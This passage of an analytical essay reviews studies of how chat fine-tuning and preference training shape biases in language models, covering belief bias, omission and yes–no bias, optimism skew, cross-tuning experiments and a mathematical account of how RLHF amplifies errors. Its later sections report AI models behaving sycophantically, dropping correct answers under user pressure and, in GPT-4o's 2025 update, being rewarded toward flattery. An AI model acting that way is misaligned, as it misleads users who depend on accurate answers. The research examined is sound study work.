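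But a model that ignored logic, accepting every believable conclusion and rejecting every unbelievable one, would have a very large belief bias. Base GPT-3's near-zero scores therefore suggest that neither logic nor believability had much effect on its answers in this format. Other base models may behave differently. Itzhak and colleagues note that Dasgupta and colleagues observed belief bias in a pretrained model in 2022.

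The belief scores also have a ceiling, so a model can score as less biased just by getting better at neutral arguments, which use made-up words. Suppose a model correctly rejects 95% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. If it rejects 40% of invalid neutral arguments, its score is 0.55, but if it rejects 90% of them, its score is 0.05. GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, had lower belief scores than either tuned GPT-3 model. OpenAI never released its base version, so nobody outside the company could run the before-and-after test on it.

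### Inaction and "no" in moral dilemmas

In the second major comparison, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for two biases in moral advice. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when inaction has the worse result or when rewording the dilemma reverses what inaction leads to. Yes–no bias is a tendency to favor either "yes" or "no" as an answer, regardless of what that answer means.

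404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the yes–no bias with a person who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. The model is asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and also whether they should stay on the call instead of helping. A model that answers "no" to both questions has advised the person both to stay and to leave.

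The first study compared 285 Americans with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

In the other nine problems, inaction can look like altruism. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

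Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, confirmed the omission bias and found the yes–no bias. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, changing the wording of the question shifted answers by 4.6 percentage points for people and by 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat model showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Cheung's team concluded that both biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use.

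A base model that answered "yes" and "no" at random would show neither bias, so its result alone could be another floor effect. Centaur's training should have taught it to answer questions like these, but it still lacked the biases. Its result therefore strengthens the comparison between the base and chat models, and also shows that not all fine-tuning produces these biases.

Centaur's results don't establish what the base model had learned, though. People in these experiments show little yes–no bias, so training on human answers could remove a tendency hidden in the base model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because Llama's chat version had gone through instruction tuning as well. Cautious example answers could have had the same effect as raters who liked caution. Still, Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of responses are not enough to detect such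 biases, which seems right.

### What a "no" can mean

Later work suggests that the yes–no bias is several biases. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the human tendency to agree with survey questions and found that models leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated three possible causes in ten newer chat models. A model might favour the word "no", whichever option comes last, or a particular verdict, such as affirming what the question proposes.

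Huang asked models whether they approved or opposed a course of action, reversed the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the same course 91 percentage points more often when "no" meant endorsing it. The answer word accounted for 70 of those points and its position for 21. With neutral labels, the model had no detectable preference for either verdict.

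GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes–no test, with a gap of 8 points that could be chance. With neutral labels and reasoning off, however, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 42 points. A bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this preference on the first test. Huang tested only finished models, but the result complicates the Llama comparison, because chat training could have changed how readily Llama approves things or only which words it favours.

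Omission bias is also hard to distinguish from a tendency to answer "no". *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 218 pairs of dilemmas with the same two outcomes but opposite defaults. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put it down only if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will put it down unless the driver stops him.

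To consistently favor the deer's death, a model should answer "yes" to telling the friend to proceed and "no" to stopping him. With two "no" answers, the deer suffers in the first version and dies in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. They count two "yes" answers as action bias. A model answering at random would give each pair 25% of the time.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias |
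|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% |

Most of the models still favoured inaction, so the earlier finding extends beyond a few old models and 13 dilemmas. But GPT-4o, one of the four models in the 2025 study, did not favour inaction here. The larger model in each family was also less biased than the smaller one, though both were chat models. If chat training creates omission bias, the strength of that bias must depend a lot on the starting model or on details of the training.

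These rates don't describe moral questions in general. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers from different schools disagreed, and this selection raised the average rate in the eight main models from 17% to 30%. More importantly, inaction is always the "no" answer in their pairs, so a model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question would get a high score. A third question, whether the driver will let the friend go ahead, would help because "yes" would then mean doing nothing.

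Changing the prompt also changed the biases, without any training. Asking the eight main models to reason step by step cut the average omission rate from 30% to 14% but raised action bias from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the situation with the default reversed raised omission bias to 57%. A before-and-after comparison could therefore pick up a difference in how the two models respond to the prompt, for example if the chat model reasons first and the base model answers at once.

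### When "optimism" is an inconsistent pair of probabilities

Cho and Koshiyama's *OptimismBench* compares eleven base models with their chat versions, the largest set of matched pairs. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop starting to sell online. Each model gave the probability of success in one conversation and the probability of failure in another. The two should add up to 100%.

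They call their measure of optimism Skew, and define it as the stated chance of success minus the chance implied by the failure question:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

A positive Skew is supposed to show optimism and a negative one pessimism. But the formula adds the two probabilities, so swapping them doesn't change the result. A model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure has a Skew of −15, and so does one that gives it a 15% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure. The first forecast is surely more optimistic, but both count as equally pessimistic.

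A model can also be wildly optimistic without affecting Skew. If it gives every start-up a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure, its Skew is zero. Skew measures a kind of incoherence, namely whether the two probabilities add up to more or less than 100%.

We need the two probabilities separately to assess optimism, and Cho and Koshiyama report them for six chat models. As a simple summary, the last column below gives the average of the two estimates of success, P(success) and 100 − P(failure).

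| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Average estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Haiku scores as optimistic on Skew and Sonnet as pessimistic, but both gave success an average probability of about 47%, and Haiku gave failure a higher probability than success. GPT-5.4 mini gave high probabilities to both outcomes, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as joint inflation, not directional optimism. They also describe Sonnet as underestimating good outcomes, but that would be true only if success were more common than Sonnet's estimate. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so they can't show whether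 it is, and they can't be used to measure calibration.

The base-and-chat comparison reports Skew alone:

| Model | Base | Chat | Change | Usable base answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | At least 91% |
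| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | 58–63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | 58–63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | At least 91% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | 11% |

After chat training, the total of the two probabilities fell in every Qwen pair and rose in every Llama pair. This is good evidence that something in each developer's chat training shifts the total in a particular direction. However, these aren't nine independent confirmations, because models from one family share much of their training.

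Qwen3-14B's total fell from about 116% to 100%, which could mean lower estimates of success, lower estimates of failure, or both. Because of this ambiguity, the table doesn't show that chat training made Qwen less optimistic or Llama more so. Coherence improved in five pairs, where chat training brought Skew closer to zero, and worsened in six, where Skew moved further away. Cho and Koshiyama write that training "compresses bias" in all five Qwen pairs, but the two smallest Qwen models ended up further from zero.

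A model can have an average Skew of zero without being coherent. Its two probabilities might total 130% on half the scenarios and 70% on the rest, or it might give arbitrary numbers centred on 50. Either could explain Qwen3-4B's base score of +0.4. In that case, the chat version's −15.5 would reflect a consistent lean that replaced noise, rather than the loss of a coherent view.

The share of usable answers matters for the same reason. Only 11% of base Mistral's answers were in a readable format, compared with all of its chat version's, so we can learn very little from that pair. About four in ten answers from the two larger Llama base models were unusable. Cho and Koshiyama found that whether an answer was usable was unrelated to whether the question asked about success or failure, which removes one possible source of a false Skew. But the remaining answers might still come disproportionately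 from scenarios that the base models handled well. All the models also received about 1,000 tokens of instructions, and only the chat models had been trained to follow instructions.

### Does the perspective check rule out sycophancy?

A chat model might inflate the chance of success to please the user. To test this, Cho and Koshiyama rewrote the scenarios to be about "you" or a friend instead of a stranger. The effect was under two points in the two models they checked, and they concluded that sycophancy did not explain the results.

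That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a model gives success and failure a 50% chance each when a story is about a stranger, but 65% and 35% when it is about "you". The second forecast is much more encouraging, yet Skew is zero in both cases. Comparing Skew across perspectives would therefore miss the kind of flattery that a worried user is most likely to get. The check also didn't include a stated hope or belief, so it doesn't resemble the café owner's question or the usual tests of sycophancy.

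Another of Cho and Koshiyama's experiments looks more like the yes–no bias. They asked seven chat models how strongly they would recommend an action, from 0 to 100, and in a separate prompt how strongly they would recommend the alternative. Llama 3.3 70B's two ratings added up to only about 30 on average. Low ratings for both are closer to saying "no" twice than to caution, as Cho and Koshiyama call it, because a preference for inaction would raise the rating for the alternative.

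### Which stage changed the answers?

The comparisons support the limited claim that chat training can cause large and consistent changes in how the same underlying model answers a test of bias. Depending on the case, the training may create a bias or bring out one that the base model already had, as it did with the certainty effect in Mistral.

Most of the comparisons don't isolate preference training. Llama 3.1's chat version went through instruction tuning as well as preference training, as did the chat models in most of the *OptimismBench* pairs. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's rewards put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, but their data can't distinguish this from a difference in the example answers used in instruction tuning.

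Flan-T5 and the tuned Mistral 7B are more useful here because they had instruction tuning but no RLHF, according to Itzhak and colleagues. Their belief bias scores rose by 0.25 to 0.53, so a model can do worse on that test without preference training. A rise in belief bias between a base model and a chat model is therefore poor evidence that human raters caused it.

Only the comparison between the two tuned GPT-3 models comes close to isolating the effect of RLHF. The certainty score rose from 0.24 to 0.67, while the belief scores rose by 0.02 and 0.10. If RLHF was responsible, it affected one bias much more than the other. But OpenAI did not publish exactly how the models differed, and a single example of the answer format lowered the later model's certainty score from 0.67 to 0.43.

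A better test would use a developer's copies of one model saved after text prediction, after instruction tuning and after preference training. Researchers would score all three the same way, give the base model examples of the answer format, and report accuracy on the control prompts. This would show at which stage the answers changed. To find out whether the data, the base model or chance caused the change, they would also have to repeat the fine-tuning with different data and random seeds.

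## Fine-tuning experiments that swap data and random seeds

Comparing a chat model before and after fine-tuning can't show whether fine-tuning introduced a bias or brought out a tendency left by pretraining (the text-prediction stage). Swapping the fine-tuning data can help separate these explanations. If the bias comes from the fine-tuning data, different base models should acquire it from the same dataset, whereas a bias that comes from the base model should appear whichever dataset researchers use.

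Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call this method cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data used to make each one's official tuned version. For OLMo-7B this was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and for T5-11B it was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases. Thirty of the biases came from Malberg and colleagues' set of tests, and the other two were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments.

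### The same data with a different seed

The three runs in each combination differed only in their random seed, which controls random parts of training such as the order of the examples. The table gives the scores from all three runs for four of the biases.

| Base model and data | Belief bias, valid arguments | Framing | Certainty effect | Status quo bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 |
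| OLMo, Flan | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 |
| T5, Flan | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by no more than two percentage points within any combination of model and dataset, but the biases were much less stable. A researcher who fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 only once could have found a strong status quo bias in the human direction or an even stronger one in the opposite direction. Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds for this combination averaged 0.10, while the bias scores averaged only 0.11 in absolute value.

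In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score also varied with the random seed, from 0.73 to 0.82. Most of the before-and-after comparisons in the previous section had only one tuned model per base model, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Averaging scores over seeds helps predict those of the official tuned models, but only partly. The correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for Flan-T5, so the averages account for roughly a quarter and a third of the variation in the official scores. Some of the mismatch may come from shortcuts Itzhak and colleagues took to save computing time, rather than from chance. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

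### Grouping models by their biases

To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers combined each model's 32 scores into a bias vector. They then grouped the vectors by base model and, separately, by dataset, and checked which grouping put similar models together.

One measure of this is the silhouette score. If a model's average distance is *a* to the others in its group and *b* to those in the other group, its silhouette is

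(b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The average was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups, so the base model mattered more than the dataset.

But 0.104 is very weak in absolute terms. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.25 indicates no substantial structure. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases, so sharing a base brought models only about 11% closer. Sharing a dataset brought them about 4% closer. Noise from the seeds pushes both figures down, so the true resemblance may be stronger. Still, the result doesn't justify the paper's claim that models "overwhelmingly retain their pretraining biases".

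The evidence is clearer for some individual biases. On belief bias for valid arguments, all six OLMo models scored negative and all six T5 models scored positive, whichever dataset they were trained on. The framing results look similar, with every OLMo model scoring higher than every T5 model. However, the official models reversed that order, with Flan-T5 scoring 0.44 on framing and the tuned OLMo 0.35, so the gap may depend on the training shortcuts.

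Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B without LoRA. Based on scores for individual scenarios, grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by dataset. This is encouraging, but six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by base model would score highest one time in ten even if the base model made no difference.

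OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, and each comes from a single pretraining run, so an effect attributed to pretraining could come from any of these differences or from the random seed. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared ten copies of a small model that differed only in their pretraining seed. The copies' overall scores for social stereotypes stayed within 4 percentage points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19. If cognitive biases vary similarly, a bias could come from the pretraining seed rather than the text.

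### How tuning can raise a bias that pretraining shaped

The same group concluded in 2023 that tuning introduces or strengthens biases. This is compatible with the new result, because tuning can raise the level of bias while the base model determines the pattern. Suppose two base models score zero for both anchoring and framing. After tuning on either dataset, the first scores 0.5 for anchoring and 0.1 for framing, and the second scores 0.1 and 0.5. Tuning has raised every score, but the tuned models still group perfectly by base model.

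Cross-tuning compares tuned models only with each other, so it can't detect anything that models learn from both datasets, such as how to choose between options. It therefore can't show that tuning has little effect.

Tuning does not always shift scores in the direction of human bias. In the official OLMo models, it raised the belief-bias score from 0.00 to 0.53 on invalid arguments but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.32 on valid ones.

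It is also unclear whether the base models already contained the biases in a hidden form. Itzhak and colleagues assume a "latent bias" but don't measure it, and a base model might instead make some biases easier to learn from almost any data. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal pathways behind anchoring were largely the same for high and low anchors within one model, but carried over less well between a base model and its tuned version. This gives some reason for caution about assuming a latent bias.

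The cross-tuned models are small and old by current standards, and LoRA may preserve more of the base model than full fine-tuning would. Most importantly for the question of human preferences, both datasets contain only example answers, so the experiment doesn't test preference training.

### Crossing starting models with preference data

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with preference data, using a test of polite speech. In one scenario, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker privately thinks it deserves one star out of five. The model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". A formula from research on human politeness describes the value of each remark:

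U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression.

Information measures how well the remark conveys the true rating, and kindness measures how good a rating the listener is likely to infer from it. Impression measures how well the remark signals the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The researchers estimated the weight on each from the model's choices at successive points in preference training.

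One experiment combined chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with two feedback datasets and two training methods, DPO and the reinforcement learning method PPO. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, led the models to put more weight on information. Training on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness, led them to put more weight on kindness. The largest shifts in these weights came in the first quarter of training. Qwen generally put more weight on information than Llama did, and training both on the same dataset did not make them converge.

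Murthy and colleagues suggest that the choice of base model and pretraining data may matter more than the feedback dataset or training method. The experiment supports only part of that, because both starting models had already been through their developers' chat training, which could have caused the lasting difference. A preference for kindness isn't necessarily an error, although it could lead to one if a user needs to know that a cake is bad.

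Differences between starting models can also carry over into the reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama version gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma version to words about relationships. The base models showed the same difference, which suggests that it began in pretraining. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to reduce the gap substantially.

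Instruction data had a larger effect in an experiment on political and social opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that training a small Llama 3 model on one instruction dataset raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, while training on another raised it by only one point. Swapping instruction data may change opinions more than cold biases because a single example answer can express an opinion but can't show anchoring.

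Preference training on UltraFeedback then had a smaller effect, though one method still raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally smaller changes to the similar opinions in the preferred and rejected answers. When they built pairs whose answers clearly differed in opinion, preference training could change the opinions the model expressed.

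### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Studies that test sycophancy at each stage of training disagree about where it begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three model families whose developers had released a version from each stage. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On one test, the base models abandoned correct answers under pressure 59% to 78% of the time, more often than the finished models did.

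Some apparent sycophancy may be instability rather than agreement. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested for this by inserting a moral verdict as the model's first answer, then adding either a challenge or a neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B reversed the verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark.

Even after subtracting these reversals, Huang and Cai found that most models yielded to users before any chat training. The models didn't necessarily learn this habit from ordinary text, because pretraining can also include instruction-style data. When OLMo-3's developers added such data late in pretraining, the extra reversals caused by an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points.

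The questions on which a model yields to pressure seem to depend more on its later training. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would sway the finished Tülu 3 8B, beyond what its answers without pressure showed. Predicting from the version saved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a different chat model built on the same base removed only 19%. The gap is partly because the saved version was already close to the finished one. Even so, sharing a base model did not make the two chat models yield on the same questions.

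Another reason for the disagreement is that the studies measure different behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that a claim in the prompt shifted the answers of every base model they tested, and that a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable person's. But base models rarely dropped an answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every chat model did so more often than its base model. This suggests that deference to claims starts in pretraining, while giving in to a bare objection mostly comes later.

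*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for the role of later training. In four of five model families, the number of correct answers that misleading hints overturned in the base model was less than 5% of the number in the chat model. However, these are counts rather than rates, and a base model that gets fewer questions right without the hints has fewer correct answers to lose.

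### Swapping the preferred and rejected answers

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of preference data more directly by changing the data while keeping the starting model the same. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. For OLMo-3 7B, the rate was 12% after instruction tuning and 32% after the official preference training.

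In much of the official data, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a very small one wrote the rejected answers. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on the same test. Preference training on only this part of the data produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that training favoured the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

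Researchers found no examples of sycophantic agreement in the official preference data, and only 4% of the data was longer conversations. The model seems to have learned the difference between the two writers from many ordinary-looking answers. Across 15 runs with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers, without contrasting them with rejected ones, produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy.

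This is strong evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't show that human raters contribute to it, because AI models wrote the answers and the preference labels depended on which model wrote each one. The 0.6% rate isn't necessarily ideal, because the test doesn't measure whether the model still accepts valid corrections.

The choice of data also helps explain why preference training raises sycophancy in some models and not in others. The official preference training for Tülu 3 8B slightly lowered its sycophancy rate. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but used answers from the large and small Qwen models, preference training more than doubled the rate.

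## When optimising a reward strengthens an error

Preference training raised sycophancy in some of these experiments and lowered it in others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when each should happen. Their theorem covers any measurable feature of an answer, so it also has implications for cold biases.

### The best policy for a given reward

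The base policy, π₀, is the model that preference training starts from, usually an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. For each prompt, the policy assigns a probability π₀(y) to every possible answer y. The learned reward, r(y), is the reward model's score for that answer.

Training aims for a new policy π whose answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The quantity to maximise is

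average reward under π − KL(π, π₀)/β.

Here β is the optimisation pressure. The larger it is, the less the penalty counts and the further the model can move in search of reward. (Many papers use β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β here.)

Because r(y) is the same as ln(exp(βr(y)))/β, the whole expression equals the average, over answers from π, of

(1/β) × ln[π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) / π(y)].

The products π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) don't add up to 1, but they do after we divide them by their sum, Z. They then form a policy of their own:

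π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z.

In terms of π*, the quantity to maximise is (ln Z)/β − KL(π, π*)/β. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*, so π* is the best possible policy.

Ideal training therefore multiplies the probability of every base answer by exp(βr) and rescales. At β = 1, if one answer earns one more point of reward than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7. An answer the base policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, so on this account optimisation can amplify existing errors but not create new ones.

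### When a behaviour becomes more common

Let g(y) measure some behaviour, for example 1 if an answer contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Write w for the weight exp(βr) and E₀ for an average over the base policy's answers, so that Z = E₀[w]. After training, the average of g is E₀[g × w]/E₀[w]. Subtracting the original average gives

change in g = (E₀[g × w] − E₀[g] × E₀[w]) / E₀[w] = Cov₀(g, w) / Z.

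Z is always positive, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight under the base policy, meaning that it is overrepresented among the base policy's high-reward answers.

For an error that is either present or absent, the result is easiest to read as odds. If the base policy errs with probability p, and the average weight is m₁ for answers with the error and m₀ for answers without it, then

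new odds of an error = p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀.

When the pressure is weak enough, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the error rate changes by approximately β × p(1 − p) × reward gap. The error therefore becomes more common if the reward gap is positive and rarer if it is negative.

Suppose that a base policy makes an error in 30% of its answers and that β is 1. Suppose also that all answers with the error earn one reward and all answers without it earn another. A reward gap of +0.5 in favour of the error multiplies the odds of an error by exp(0.5), or 1.65. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.71, so the error rate rises from 30% to 41%. The table gives this case and others.

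| Reward gap | From 30%, β = 1 | From 1%, β = 1 | From 30%, β = 5 | From 1%, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 41.4% | 1.6% | 83.9% | 11.0% |
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| −0.5 | 20.6% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

At β = 1, the rate of the rare error changes by less than a percentage point in either direction, because p(1 − p) is 0.21 for a 30% error rate but only 0.01 for a 1% rate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is almost immune to amplification, but this depends on β. At β = 5, the same reward gap makes the 1% error eleven times as common. A gap of 2.5 at β = 1 would have the same effect, because only the product of β and the reward matters.

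Real rewards vary within each group, so the average gap can be misleading. Suppose every answer with the error receives 1 point, while 95% of correct answers receive 0 and the other 5% receive 3. The average reward is then 0.85 higher for errors. At β = 1, errors rise from 30% to 37%, as the gap suggests. At β = 3, they fall to 2%, because the exponential weighting strongly favours the few correct answers that score 3. Similarly, a few very high-scoring errors could make errors more common even when correct answers have the higher average reward.

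A similar theorem covers best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the ranking of the answers affects which one is kept. If every answer with the error outranked every answer without it, choosing the best of four would raise the error rate from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If the ranking were reversed, the rate would fall to 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

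### How raters' choices become a reward gap

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers under the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Rearranging this gives the difference in reward as the log-odds of the rater's choice, ln(P/(1 − P)). If raters choose an answer with an error over one without it 62% of the time, the difference is about 0.5. So a modest preference among raters is enough to produce the rise from 30% to 41%.

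The reward gap equals the average of these log-odds over pairs in which exactly one answer contains the error. This is exact if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data. If the fit is poor, a positive gap is guaranteed only when the tilt is large enough to outweigh the misfit.

The average log-odds of raters preferring one kind of answer can be negative even when they prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose 95% of the answers that agree with a mistaken user beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 5% are so outrageous that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then prefer agreement in 57% of comparisons, yet the average reward gap, measured in log-odds, is about −0.08. So knowing that raters usually prefer agreement is not quite enough to predict that training will increase it.

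Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the second reason is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If they are right, using independent raters should reduce sycophancy, but they didn't test this.

Developers often combine several reward signals, and the signals' average gaps add up. This may help explain why GPT-4o became more sycophantic in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". If, hypothetically, the main signal had a gap of −0.5 for sycophantic answers and the ratings had one of +0.8, the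 combined gap would be +0.3, so the overall reward would now encourage sycophancy instead of discouraging it.

### Testing the theorem on reward models

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used questions assembled by Sharma and colleagues, mostly from TriviaQA, a trivia test, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In each prompt, the user either suggested an answer or objected to the model's first one. The researchers generated 64 answers per prompt with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

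The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected than when the user suggested an answer.

Next, the researchers applied best-of-N selection to a different model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. As N increased, agreement with the user became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative gap. A version of the model that had also gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic.

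The best-of-N result is less impressive because the same reward model both measured the gap and picked the winning answers, so selection was bound to favour agreement wherever the reward model did. The test does show that a gap measured on one model's answers predicts what happens to another model's answers. The reinforcement learning result bears more directly on whether optimising a reward strengthens an error, but it compares only one pair of models, before and after training.

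The share of prompts with a positive gap is also uncertain. Answers written under an instruction to be supportive may differ in tone and length as well as in agreement, and the researchers acknowledge that reward models may have responded to the style. Some prompts also don't involve errors, such as one in which the user suggests "Blue" as the answer to "What is your favorite color?"

Even if 30% to 40% of prompts do have a positive gap, most have a negative one, so preference training may not raise sycophancy overall. Suppose 35% of prompts have a gap of +0.5, the other 65% have a gap of −0.5, and the model starts by agreeing with the user 30% of the time on every prompt. At β = 1, the average rate falls to 28%. The overall result depends on the size of the gaps and on how often the model already agrees on each prompt, which is compatible with the mixed findings of Yang and colleagues.

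### A penalty for agreement

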